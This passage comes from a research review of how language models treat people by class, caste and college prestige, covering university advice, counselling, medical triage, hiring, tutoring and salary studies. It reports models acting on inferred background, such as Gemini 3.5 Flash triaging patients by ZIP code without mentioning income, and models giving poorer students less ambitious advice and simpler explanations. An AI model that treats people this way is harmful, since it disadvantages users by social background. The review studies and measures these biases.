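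The researchers scored each university's reputation from its place in the QS world rankings:

reputation = (1200 − rank) ÷ 1199

A university ranked first scores 1, and one outside the top 1,200 scores 0. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | High-class | Moderate-class | Low-class | Fall from high to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 12% |
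| Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 16% |

Mistral's averages correspond to ranks of about 44th for high-class students and 514th for low-class ones. This probably overstates the typical difference, because a few unranked universities can pull an average down a long way.

Shailya and colleagues call this "digital gatekeeping" because the models steered poorer students away from universities that might have offered them scholarships. Cost may explain some of the answers, since a cheaper university is sensible advice for someone with little money, but it doesn't explain all of them. When the prompt mentioned only class, Gemma most often suggested Boston University, a private university with high fees, to low-class students.

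The study also scored how accessible each university was, using the distance between the capital of the student's country and the capital of the university's country. This measure deserves little weight because Gemma's average for high-class students was 0.125, lower than the stated formula allows for any two places on Earth.

When given information about class, these models clearly associated it with prestige. They might also guess class from a university's name, but the study did not test this.

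Newer models can also show lower expectations of poorer students. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, act as school counsellors and choose among four answers. When the description said almost nothing else about a student, the label "low-income" lowered the models' college advice by 0.42 points on a four-point scale, compared with the advice for "a student", and "affluent" raised it by 0.47. Across socioeconomic labels, the average shift in answers was 0.31 points with minimal information and 0.08 when the description included average grades and attendance. Phelps's formula predicts this drop. GPT-5.2 showed very little bias, while Grok showed the most by class.

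Stated low income made the models' advice less ambitious in counselling but improved applicants' odds in admissions, probably in part because the tasks differ. A counsellor is partly predicting where a student will end up, and money affects that, while an admissions officer can treat the same grades as more impressive when the student had fewer advantages. The studies also used different models. A hardship test is therefore informative about college tier only if it uses the same model and task as the tier test.

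### When models act on inferred background

A model can associate a cue with wealth without using it in its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some associated with the country's elite. For a person with each surname, the models first divided 100 points among possible levels of university prestige or types of secondary school. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status options 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave them 54 more. The gap was only six or seven points for GPT-5.4 Nano and Llama 4 Maverick.

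The same models then scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, academic places, research fellowships and legal aid. Surnames hardly affected the scores. For five models, including Gemini and Claude, the study ruled out an average effect as large as 0.1 standard deviations. Results for the other three were borderline or too imprecise. A model's success on an inference test is therefore weak evidence that it uses the inference when scoring candidates.

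College names may be harder for a model to ignore than surnames because they also indicate an applicant's credentials. A model that gives weight to a college for that reason could also bring in assumptions about income.

At least one current model has acted on inferred income. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of headaches, blurred vision and nausea, and varied what the patient said about money or where they lived. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent 23% of patients to the emergency room when they mentioned living in one of the nicer postcodes, and 73% when they were uninsured or lived in public housing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 63% of patients with private insurance and all of those without insurance. GPT-5.4-mini sent at least 87% whatever the patient said, which left little room for a difference.

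When patients gave only a ZIP code, Gemini sent 75% of those from low-income areas and 64% of those from high-income ones. The rate was higher for the low-income area in all six pairs of ZIP codes. Claude showed no gap, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no consistent one. None of Gemini's 2,100 written explanations in this part of the study mentioned income or location.

Gemini therefore responded to inferred hardship in the same direction as stated hardship, as the hardship test requires of an income proxy, while Claude responded only to stated hardship. Income may not fully explain the result, because ZIP codes also differ in racial make-up, and the study used only one set of symptoms. Still, the study shows that two current models can react alike to stated hardship and differently to an indirect sign of it.

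Safeguards may also work better against stated class than against indirect signs of it. In *SocioEval*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose between two people described only by class, such as a working-class and an upper-class candidate for a job. The share of biased answers ranged from 0.42% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 33.75% for Mistral Small. It averaged about 2% on questions about education and 25% on questions about lifestyle. The paper also reports that occupations and neighbourhoods drew biased answers without triggering refusals, but its results section gives no rate for this. A college name might also avoid triggering the same safeguards, though the study did not test one.

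### College tier and class cues in hiring

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in hiring in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*. They varied the university's tier, the city, the applicant's hobbies and other details on real, anonymised CVs, while keeping skills and work experience fixed. The hobbies signalled class, so an American applicant might list either squash and rowing or watching television and bingo. Three recent models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash) each played every member of a hiring committee that scored applicants, debated and voted.

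Applicants from top-tier universities scored 0.14 to 0.32 points higher than those from the bottom tier, but the hiring rates differed by only one or two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues see this as unfairness that an audit of final decisions would miss. The committees were very lenient, hiring about 93% of applicants in a follow-up experiment before the researchers tried any remedy. A gap in scores can't change many decisions when nearly everyone passes, though it could in a more selective process.

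The American tiers were also fairly close together. The bottom one included Ohio State and Purdue, both well-regarded public universities, so the experiment provides little evidence about regional public universities or community colleges.

These results don't show that the models used tier as a proxy for income. The researchers combined tiers and hobbies mostly at random, so their data can show whether bingo and a low-tier university move scores in the same direction. The data can't cleanly show the effect of stating an applicant's income, because hobbies only hint at income and there were no CVs without hobbies for comparison.

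The stated-income test therefore still needs a proper trial in hiring with American undergraduate colleges, although one study of Indian applicants has varied family income and college tier together. For the analyst job, a researcher could compare two colleges in New York State, Stony Brook and Columbia, and add "Pell Grant recipient" to both résumés in some pairs. Other pairs would have a neutral line in the same place, such as membership of a student society. If Columbia's lead were smaller in the Pell Grant pairs, some of that lead probably came from assumptions about money. The Pell Grant line could also make the Columbia graduate look more impressive for having got there with less help, which would hide the effect. Adding pairs that state a high family income would help to detect this.

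With the noise assumed earlier, an ordinary audit needs about 800 pairs of résumés to detect a gap of 0.05 points. Detecting that stated income halves that gap would take about 6,300 pairs with the Pell Grant line and another 6,300 with the neutral one.

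## College tier and caste in India

Indian law reserves about 60% of places at the leading public engineering colleges, mostly by caste. A famous college name is therefore a weaker sign of an applicant's caste than its prestige might suggest.

### Caste categories and reserved admission

Caste is a hereditary social hierarchy that originated in Hinduism but also exists among non-Hindu Indians. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) explains that caste has four broad groups (Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya and Shudra), which contain thousands of smaller communities. The government uses different categories for quotas. Scheduled Castes (SC) are mainly Dalits, whom other castes once treated as "untouchable". Scheduled Tribes (ST) are tribal communities outside the caste system, and Other Backward Classes (OBC) are castes in the middle of the hierarchy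 that remain disadvantaged. Everyone else belongs to the General category.

The best-known engineering colleges are the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), which admit students through a very competitive national exam, the JEE Advanced. The National Institutes of Technology (NITs) usually come next, followed by state government colleges and private ones. But private colleges vary widely. The official 2025 engineering ranking put the private BITS Pilani 11th and VIT Vellore 16th, both ahead of NIT Surathkal at 17th. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) chose colleges for an experiment from this ranking.

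IITs and NITs follow national quotas. A 2006 law on admission to central institutions reserves 15% of seats for SC students, 7.5% for ST students and 27% for OBC students below an income limit. A 2019 constitutional amendment allowed a further 10% for students from poorer families outside those three categories. Anyone can compete for the remaining 40.5%. State colleges follow their state's quotas, and some private colleges, including BITS Pilani, have none based on caste.

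The table compares the national quotas with the make-up of all Indian students in the education ministry's All India Survey on Higher Education for 2021–22.

| Category | Share of all students | Seats reserved at IITs and NITs |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes | 15.3% | 15% |
| Scheduled Tribes | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| Other Backward Classes | 37.8% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 40.6% | 10%, for poorer families |

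If the IITs fill their reserved seats, learning that a recent graduate attended one should hardly change a screener's estimate of the chance that the graduate is from a Scheduled Caste. Even if General students took every open seat, they would hold 50.5% of all seats, so attending an IIT would multiply the odds of a General background by only about 1.5. "Ivy-Plus" is much stronger evidence of a rich family than "IIT" is of a General background.

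A college's name is a better indicator of caste for older graduates, because the OBC quota began only in 2008. The name may also indicate wealth better than caste, since most of the quotas are based on caste and many students pay for years of coaching before the entrance examination.

Other details on an Indian résumé can reveal much more. New graduates often list their entrance rank, and a rank within the SC list directly identifies their category. An overall rank can also be revealing. Open seats in computer science at IIT Bombay usually go to roughly the top 70 candidates nationally, so a graduate of that course with an overall rank of 2,000 almost certainly took a reserved seat, though not necessarily one reserved by caste.

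Many résumés also name the school board. CBSE and ICSE are national boards, and most ICSE schools are private and teach in English. Each state has its own board, and many state-board schools teach in Hindi or a regional language. English-language schooling is more common among richer and higher-caste families.

These clues are stronger evidence together than separately. Suppose, using invented figures, that regional-language schooling is twice as common among SC students at a college as among its other students, and state-board schooling is 1.5 times as common. If the two clues were independent, an applicant with both would have about a 35% chance of being from an SC background, up from 15%. In practice the clues overlap, so the actual chance would be lower.

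A language model's judgements may not reflect this arithmetic. Seth and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Dominant castes appeared far more often than their share of the population would justify, even when the prompt asked for a story different from the previous ones. A model with a similar skew might treat an IIT graduate as General category, whatever the quotas imply. This is a guess, because writing stories is a different task from reading applications.

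### How Indian employers respond to caste

Two field experiments provide a human baseline. Both used surnames to signal caste, and neither set out to measure the effect of the college.

For *The Legacy of Social Exclusion*, Thorat and Attewell (2007) sent 4,808 applications for 548 private-sector jobs advertised in newspapers. Compared with equally qualified applicants with high-caste Hindu surnames, applicants with Dalit surnames had 0.67 times the odds of a positive response, and those with Muslim names had 0.33 times the odds. If employers responded positively to 10% of the high-caste applicants, these ratios would imply positive responses to about 7% of Dalit applicants and 3.5% of Muslim applicants.

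For *Labor Market Discrimination in Delhi* (2009), Banerjee, Bertrand and colleagues sent 3,160 résumés for 371 software and call-centre jobs in and around Delhi. They found no evidence of discrimination against Muslims for either type of job, or of caste discrimination for the software jobs. For the call-centre jobs, employers favoured upper-caste applicants over OBC applicants and, to a lesser extent, over SC applicants.

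The studies covered different jobs, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Employers may also have found technical skills easier to judge from a résumé than the manner and spoken English that call centres want, in which case Phelps's formula for statistical discrimination would predict a larger caste gap for call centres. Both experiments took place about twenty years ago. Most of the research on language models concerns engineering students or software workers, for whom the evidence of caste discrimination by human employers is weakest.

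### Simpler explanations for less privileged students

*Compounding Disadvantage* is the main study to vary caste and college tier together. It tested whether four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B) teach students differently based on their background. The researchers created profiles of 100 fictional Indian students and 100 fictional American students. The Indian profiles listed caste, college tier, location, language of schooling, school board, gender, income and disability. The American profiles listed race instead of caste, and type of school instead of language of schooling and school board.

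Each profile was a short string of labels, such as "General from IIT from Metro area English-medium educated CBSE board Male low-income". None of the labels described what the student knew. The college label gave only a category, such as "IIT", "Ivy League" or "Community College", so the study did not test the names of particular colleges.

In one task, a model picked the most suitable of five explanations, ranked from easiest to hardest. In the other, it wrote its own explanation of a problem, drawn either from a standard mathematics benchmark or from past JEE papers. The researchers scored each written explanation by averaging three readability formulas, which estimate the American school grade needed to read a text. One of them is the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

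grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The formula counts words, sentences and syllables, so it measures how hard the prose is to read, not how advanced the mathematics is. Adding three words per sentence would raise the grade by 1.17.

The table gives the size of the main effects in standard deviations (d). In each comparison, the first group received the more complex explanations.

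| Comparison | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|
| High income against low income, both countries | 0.21 to 0.81 |
| Ivy League against community college | 0.24 to 0.46 |
| Ivy League against HBCU | 0.28 |
| IIT against state government college | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| English against Hindi or regional-language schooling | 0.14 to 0.26 |

The ranges include only statistically significant results, so they leave out cases where a model showed no clear effect. The income effect of 0.81 comes from Qwen's choices among ready-made explanations for Indian students. In explanations that models wrote, a typical income gap was about half a grade. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of JEE problems averaged a grade level of 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones. For American students, the averages were 11.23 and 10.62.

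The paper's abstract describes language of schooling as the largest single effect in India, but the income effects were larger. GPT-4o showed no significant language effect after correction for multiple tests, and on the mathematics benchmark its average was slightly higher for students from Hindi or regional-language schools. The paper's emphasis on language comes partly from extreme cases. For example, all of the most complex explanations of the benchmark problems went to English-medium students.

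The researchers also conclude that models treat prestige as a sign of ability, and the gaps at the top support this. The order below the top is less tidy. For JEE problems, GPT-4o-mini's average grades for American students were:

| Label in the profile | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Ivy League | 11.49 |
| Community college | 10.98 |
| HBCU | 10.89 |
| State flagship | 10.89 |
| Private | 10.51 |

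HBCU students received explanations exactly as complex as those for students at flagship state universities, so the HBCU gap is hard to read as a penalty for attending a Black college. Explanations for community college students were slightly more complex than either. GPT-4o's explanations of the mathematics problems followed a similar pattern, averaging 10.04 for the Ivy League, 9.47 for HBCUs and 9.33 for flagships. As with MIT in the earlier tests of prestige and country, the models seem to give the top label a bonus, and they make little consistent distinction among the rest.

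The Indian results don't exactly follow the usual hierarchy either. GPT-4o's averages for the mathematics problems were 9.00 for NITs, 8.91 for IITs, 8.66 for private colleges and 8.58 for state government colleges. According to the paper, the effect of tier appears in all four models, but GPT-OSS 20B tended in the opposite direction in several tests. For example, its explanations of JEE problems were slightly simpler for Ivy League students than for other Americans.

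The small number of profiles may explain some of this inconsistency. The American sample had only 20 students per tier, and the researchers used each profile for many problems. Their significance tests treated the explanations as independent, although 50 explanations for one student share all of that student's other attributes. If the 20 "Private" students happened to include more poor or disabled students, their average would fall for reasons unrelated to college. The p-values therefore make the smaller tier effects look more certain than they are.

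The gaps are largest when attributes are combined. Explanations averaged a grade level of 11.26 for high-income IIT students and 10.11 for low-income students at state government colleges, a gap of 1.15 grades (d = 0.47). The gap between the most and least privileged profiles overall was 2.55 grades.

The researchers argue that disadvantages compound, meaning that their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. The closest separate figures, from GPT-4o-mini's explanations of JEE problems, are 0.43 grades for income and about 0.35 for IIT against state college, which add up to 0.78, well short of the combined gap of 1.15. But with 26 IIT students and 38 high-income students in the sample, only about ten would be expected to be both. About nine would be expected to have low incomes and attend state colleges. Disability lowered GPT-4o-mini's grades by about half a grade,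 so a modest imbalance in disability between two such small groups could explain part of the difference.

Neither a high income nor an elite college fully made up for the lack of the other. Within the IITs, low- and middle-income students from disadvantaged castes received explanations of JEE problems about 0.9 grades simpler than those for high-income General students. A model that used an IIT label as strong evidence of ability should give much less weight to other labels. All IIT students have passed a demanding examination, so giving some of them simpler explanations because of income makes little sense.

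### Whether caste works through college tier

Direct comparisons between caste groups mostly found no significant difference. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of JEE problems were equally complex for General and SC students (d = 0.00). The clearest exception was GPT-4o on the mathematics problems, where the complexity of explanations averaged 9.08 for OBC students, 8.74 for General students, 8.71 for ST students and 8.66 for SC students. The OBC average was significantly higher than each of the others, a pattern that does not match any familiar caste prejudice.

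The researchers nevertheless suggest that caste acts indirectly, through college tier, income and language of schooling. Their evidence comes from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each attribute contributes to a statistical prediction of the grade level. In that analysis, belonging to a Scheduled Caste lowered the predicted grade level.

SHAP can't show that caste works through college tier. An indirect effect has two steps:

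indirect effect = effect of caste on college tier × effect of college tier on the explanation

The researchers chose each student's caste and college, and aimed for a balanced spread of both. In a balanced sample, SC students are as likely as General students to attend an IIT, so the first step, from caste to tier, is zero. The indirect effect is therefore also zero, however strongly the models respond to tier. If SC students in the sample did attend lower-tier colleges more often, that would be an accident of sampling and wouldn't show how the models treat caste.

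The idea is still plausible for real students, because their caste can affect where they study. Suppose that 30% of General students and 20% of SC students in some group attend IITs, and the rest attend state colleges. GPT-4o's gap of 0.33 grades between those two tiers would put the SC students at a small average disadvantage of about 0.03 grades, even if caste itself had no effect on the model's output.

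Adapting the stated-income test used for American colleges would better test the models' own assumptions. A researcher would describe students by caste alone, then add the college and see whether any caste gap shrank. Describing students by college first and adding caste later would test whether the models use the college to guess caste.

The null results also don't show that models are neutral about caste. Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *FairI Tales*, tested 14 models on short scenarios in which only the social group varied. In some, the model had to decide which of two people deserved credit or blame when the text gave no reason to choose either. The models associated Dalits and other marginalised groups more with negative events than with positive ones. Such forced choices exaggerate how much a label would matter on a full résumé, but they suggest that models can draw on this prejudice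 when they have little other information.

*Compounding Disadvantage* measured teaching, so its results may not carry over to selection. The models had to suit their explanations to the student's "background and learning level" with only social labels as a guide. A simpler explanation can be better, and the researchers make no claim about which level would help students most. In one example, Qwen's explanation for a privileged IIT student scored 18.66, and its explanation for a disabled, low-income ST student scored 8.42. The more complex explanation reached the right answer but made an error on the way, subtracting two voltages that can't simply be subtracted in an alternating-current circuit.

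A model that simplifies its explanations for poor students might still favour them as applicants. In Nghiem and colleagues' American admissions experiment, stated hardship greatly raised an applicant's chances.

### Salary advice and caste-linked names

*RupeeBias* comes somewhat closer to employment decisions. Nair and colleagues asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for advice on behalf of Indian technology workers about starting salaries, annual raises, counter-offers and freelance prices. Each prompt included one of 87 social labels, 24 of them for caste, while the worker's other details stayed the same.

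The main measure is the percentage gap between the amounts suggested for two labels:

gap = |A − B| ÷ average of A and B × 100

If the suggested amounts are 1,000,000 rupees for one person and 1,100,000 for another, the gap is 9.5%. For the caste labels in English prompts, the average gap ranged from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 38.3% for Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. It was 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19.4% for GPT-5.4.

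These figures measure the size of the gap within each pair but ignore which person got more, so they are not estimates of discrimination against Dalits. Random differences accumulate instead of cancelling out. If a model suggested either 1,000,000 or 1,200,000 rupees at random, regardless of caste, half of all pairs would differ by 18.2%, and the average gap would be 9.1%. Nair and colleagues set the models to their least random mode, but the published results include no control pairs to measure any remaining noise.

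A second measure, Kendall's W, is more informative about caste. It measures how consistently a model ranks the labels across prompts, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order every time). For caste in English, W was 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.15 for GPT-5.4, and 0.09 for Sarvam 105B, which was not statistically significant. A value of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.25 between the rankings from any two prompts. The two Claude models therefore had a weak but real tendency to favour the same castes across prompts, while Sarvam's gaps were much larger but mostly did not favour the same castes each time.

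W doesn't show which castes a model favoured. Nair and colleagues also compared Brahmin with Dalit workers directly, but the most consistent gaps they describe are by disability and by whether a customer lived in a city or a village.

For the questions about starting salaries, the researchers combined six real colleges (IIT Delhi, BITS Pilani, NIT Surathkal, VIT Vellore, MNIT Jaipur and Thapar Institute) with three levels of grades, and repeated all 18 combinations for every caste label. They could therefore measure how much an IIT name adds to a salary estimate, and whether it adds as much for a Dalit graduate as for a Brahmin one.

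The paper doesn't separate the effect of college from that of grades. It reports that most models put the 18 graduates in nearly the same order whatever social label they had. Caste may have shifted the estimates up or down, but it rarely changed which combinations of college and grades a model ranked higher. Nair and colleagues have published the prompts and code, so other researchers could measure the effect of college fairly easily.

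Even then, the result would cover only a narrow range of colleges, because the lowest-ranked of the six, MNIT Jaipur, was 42nd in a country with thousands of engineering colleges. The model is also advising a graduate rather than making a decision for an employer. If IIT graduates do start on higher salaries, a model that gives that answer is correct.

Most evidence on selection itself concerns names. *Caste and Occupational Identity in Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) examines how models shortlist candidates with caste-linked names. Nair and colleagues cite this paper and another study as evidence of caste-linked bias in résumé screening and in the occupations that models assign to people.

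In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had models score interview transcripts from 100 Indian and 100 British job seekers, then changed the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different caste, gender or region. The changes made no statistically significant difference. But the Indian transcripts scored lower than the British ones even without names, and the gap was related to features of the language such as sentence complexity and range of vocabulary.

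The two studies may disagree because one used full interviews and the other used résumés. An interview gives a model much more to judge, so a name should matter less. The gap between Indian and British speakers also suggests that hiding names would not remove every social clue. If a model marks down simpler English, it may disadvantage applicants from Hindi or regional-language schools even when it has no information about their caste or college.

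There is little direct evidence on how an applicant's Indian college affects hiring decisions. *Compounding Disadvantage* varied college labels in teaching, and *RupeeBias* varied college names in salary advice. The closest test is a 2026 hiring audit set in Bangalore, which varied college tier for Indian job applicants and found no effect of caste-linked surnames.

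## How to tell a credential signal from a social proxy

Suppose a language model scores the analyst applicant 0.3 points higher with a degree from Columbia than with one from Stony Brook, and the two files are otherwise identical. The college's name must have caused the gap, but a substitution audit can't show whether the model was responding to ability, family background or both. Abdullah X writes that the names researchers use in audits rarely point to "one clean attribute."

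Choosing between these explanations takes further evidence, and also a decision about what counts as a qualification.

### Splitting a gap into paths

*PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) uses a method from causal statistics to divide a gap between two groups into path-specific effects, one for each way the gap arises. Gender, for example, could affect a résumé's score in three ways. Men and women may differ in qualifications, here meaning years of experience and level of education. They may also differ in details that reveal their group but don't bear on the job, here meaning name and address. Any remaining effect of gender on the score is direct.

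Write Y(d, q, p) for the average score when the direct influence is that of group d, the qualifications are those of group q and the proxies are those of group p. With 1 for men and 0 for women:

total effect = Y(1,1,1) − Y(0,0,0)

direct effect = Y(1,0,0) − Y(0,0,0)

indirect effect = Y(1,1,1) − Y(1,0,0)

Y(1,0,0) is the average score men would get if they had women's qualifications, names and addresses. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total. The indirect effect then splits into two paths:

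qualification path = ½ × [Y(1,1,1) − Y(1,0,1) + Y(1,1,0) − Y(1,0,0)]

proxy path = ½ × [Y(1,1,1) − Y(1,1,0) + Y(1,0,1) − Y(1,0,0)]

Each path is an average of two differences because the value of a qualification can depend on the name on the résumé. If men's extra experience adds four points to résumés with men's names and two to résumés with women's names, the qualification path is three points.

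Nobody can observe Y(1,0,0) directly, so Yu and colleagues estimated such averages with two sets of statistical models, one predicting the score from the résumé's details and the other predicting the applicant's group. An error in one set has little effect on the estimates if the other is accurate.

The method needs résumés on which groups differ as they do in real life. An ordinary audit gives everyone the same qualifications, which sets the qualification path to zero. Yu and colleagues therefore generated 60,884 résumés from American population surveys and name records. The résumés cover nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction laborers aged 18 to 44. Four language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the text from 0 to 100. Four models that read images scored pictures of the same résumés, with and without a photo of the applicant.

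The researchers analysed gender and race separately, which gave 120 combinations of model, occupation, format and attribute. They describe five patterns:

| Pattern | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé has no photo and doesn't state race or gender | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel, leaving no clear total effect | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
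| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

A combination can fit more than one pattern. Each pattern with six cases deserves caution, since 120 tests at 95% confidence would produce about six false positives even if no model had any bias.

Comparing only average scores can hide effects that cancel out, and this appears to have happened in at least one case. GPT-4o-mini gave male and female software developers almost the same average score, with women ahead by 0.03 points. The qualification path favoured men by 1.63 points, while the proxy path favoured women by 0.78 and the direct effect favoured them by 0.88.

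The direct effects are harder to interpret. A text résumé contains nothing about gender beyond the recorded details, so in principle the whole effect should run through those details. Yu and colleagues suggest that models infer gender from names and education, but an inference from a name belongs on the proxy path. The direct effects more likely arise because the researchers grouped first names into a few categories, such as male-typical and female-typical, so anything a particular name conveys beyond its category is counted as a direct effect.

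Few men have female-typical names, which also makes it hard to estimate how such men would score. For accountants, Gemini's direct effect favoured men by 5.3 points and its proxy path favoured women by 6.2, although the total gap was only 1.1. These large, opposite figures probably reflect the difficulty of separating the two effects, and their sum is likely to be more reliable than either.

### Where the college name belongs

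PopResume can't measure the effect of college tier because its school names are fictional. Yu and colleagues recorded each applicant's level of education, which they counted as a qualification, and then added a school name from a list for that level. An auditor who used real colleges instead would have to decide whether to treat the name as a qualification, like level of education, or as a social proxy, like the applicant's address.

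That decision can determine the result. Suppose applicants for the analyst job from rich families score five points higher out of 100, on average, than those from poor families. Three details account for the whole gap:

| Detail | Rich applicants | Poor applicants | Points it adds | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant internship | 60% | 40% | 5 | 1 |
| Degree from a top-tier college | 50% | 20% | 10 | 3 |
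| Address in a favoured suburb | 40% | 20% | 5 | 1 |

If the auditor counts the college as a qualification, the qualification path accounts for four points of the gap and the proxy path for one, so 80% of the gap looks justified. Counting the college as a proxy swaps the figures, so 80% looks like bias. An employer and a rejected applicant could therefore each apply the method correctly to the same model, applicants and scores and reach opposite conclusions.

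It is more sensible to divide the college name's ten points between the two paths. Suppose graduates of top-tier colleges perform better than others with similar résumés, by enough to justify four of those points. Then 1.2 points of the gap (30% × 4) belong to the qualification path and 1.8 (30% × 6) to the proxy path. With the internship and the address included, the totals are 2.2 and 2.8.

The method can't produce the figure of four points. Yu and colleagues say that other classifications are possible, and that whether a path is fair is "ultimately a normative question". But how well a college's name predicts performance is a factual question, and several other tests provide evidence about it.

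### Holding qualifications fixed

Castleman and colleagues designed a résumé-screening test with correct answers. They wrote résumés for 186 job descriptions and made stronger and weaker versions by adding or removing one to three qualifications. They also made equally strong versions that differed only in wording and in cues to race and gender. A valid model should choose the stronger candidate when there is one and otherwise rate the candidates equal.

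When two candidates differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger one at least 98% of the time. When they differed by one, Claude chose the stronger candidate 87% to 93% of the time, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o-mini did so 50% to 59% of the time. When candidates for software engineering jobs were equal, GPT-5 rated them as tied 98% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B did so 18% of the time.

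This framework treats every detail as either relevant or irrelevant to the job. If the college is irrelevant, otherwise identical candidates from Columbia and Stony Brook must tie. If the college is relevant, the framework can't rank them. It ranks one candidate above another only when the first has all of the second's relevant qualifications and at least one more, and a Columbia degree doesn't include a Stony Brook degree.

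The same entry on two résumés may represent different achievements. A grade average of 3.7 can be harder to earn at one college than at another, so changing the college changes what the grade implies. A skills test or work sample that every applicant completes avoids this problem.

An auditor also has to avoid changing too much at once. Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for the male versions of résumés, which differed from the female versions in both names and descriptive wording. When they used the same wording in both versions of 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns accounted for only about a third to three-fifths of the gap, in the cases where their effect was detectable. A college audit that also changed the applicant's clubs and honours could similarly overstate the college's effect.

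Another approach is to find a comparison for which two explanations predict different results. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* includes a comparison that separates prestige from country. The models scored the National Autonomous University of Mexico about the same as Framingham State, although a simple preference for American universities would have put Framingham State clearly ahead.

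A similar comparison could separate tier from family income, because Stony Brook has a far larger share of poor students than its tier as a whole. If a model scored Stony Brook graduates below graduates of an equally selective college with richer students, selectivity could not explain the gap. The main difficulty is finding a close match, since colleges with richer students also tend to have higher-earning graduates and may be better known.

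### How the form of the answer affects the test

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) applied Castleman and colleagues' approach to 14 jobs in India. They wrote 210 résumés, 15 for each job. Of each 15, one met the requirements, seven lacked one to three required qualifications, and seven added one to three preferred ones. Human experts agreed with the intended order in about 80% of 186 comparisons.

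Four open-weight models judged the résumés in six formats: a yes-or-no shortlist decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. The table shows the percentage of jobs for which a model's average judgement fell after three required qualifications were removed from the résumé.

| Model | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
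|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36 | 71 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14 | 71 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79 | 93 | 100 |

For a backend engineering job, MiniMax's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing, but the model shortlisted both versions every time. If removing three required qualifications doesn't change the decision, changing the college name is unlikely to change it either. An audit of decisions alone could therefore miss a college preference that would matter if an employer ranked applicants by score.

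Comparisons between candidates had a different problem. All four models chose the stronger of two candidates much more often when that candidate was listed second. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate was listed first. Rankings of four showed a similar effect, with the strongest candidate doing best when listed last. An auditor who always listed Columbia second could find a large preference for Columbia in a model that had none, so an audit needs to run each pair in both orders.

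Roy and colleagues, who did not vary the college, also added names to the résumés and found little or no bias on average. Surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes made no statistically significant difference to scores or shortlisting. In a parallel test of names associated with different racial and ethnic groups, 29 comparisons were significant, all for Nemotron. Some individual gaps were large. GPT-OSS gave one weakened résumé 55 points under a Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname and 78 under another surname, but the researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and in others the Scheduled Caste or Tribe surname scored higher.

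Their results also suggest judging the size of a college effect by comparing it with the effect of removing a required skill. Removing SQL, a database skill, from the backend engineer's résumé lowered its score by 3.9 points with DeepSeek and 19.6 with GPT-OSS. A college effect of two points would therefore be about half as large as the effect of removing SQL with DeepSeek, and about a tenth as large with GPT-OSS.

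### Whether the tier effect fades

If a model uses the college as evidence of ability, the college should matter less when the file contains better evidence. Economists have applied this logic to pay. Altonji and Pierret, in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, reasoned that employers know little about new workers and so pay them partly by their credentials. As employers learn how productive each worker is, pay should depend more on productivity and less on the credential. In simplified form:

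log pay = a + (b − c × experience) × credential + (d + e × experience) × hidden ability

Hidden ability here means something the researcher can measure but employers can't see at first, such as a test score. If employers are learning, c and e should both be positive.

University prestige affects starting pay. *Employer learning, statistical discrimination and university prestige* compared Chilean graduates who were barely admitted to one of the country's two most prestigious universities with those who barely missed admission. Those admitted earned 13% more in their first year of work. Applicants so close to the cutoff should have been similar when they applied, so the premium came from attending the university or from having its name on a résumé.

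*Employer Learning and the Dynamics of Returns to Universities* tracked the earnings premium for elite university graduates in China over their careers. Even after accounting for admission scores, the premium started large, fell quickly in the early years, and later began to rise again. The early fall is consistent with employers relying less on a university's name as they learn how well a graduate works. The later rise is harder to explain this way, and might come from better first jobs leading to better later ones.

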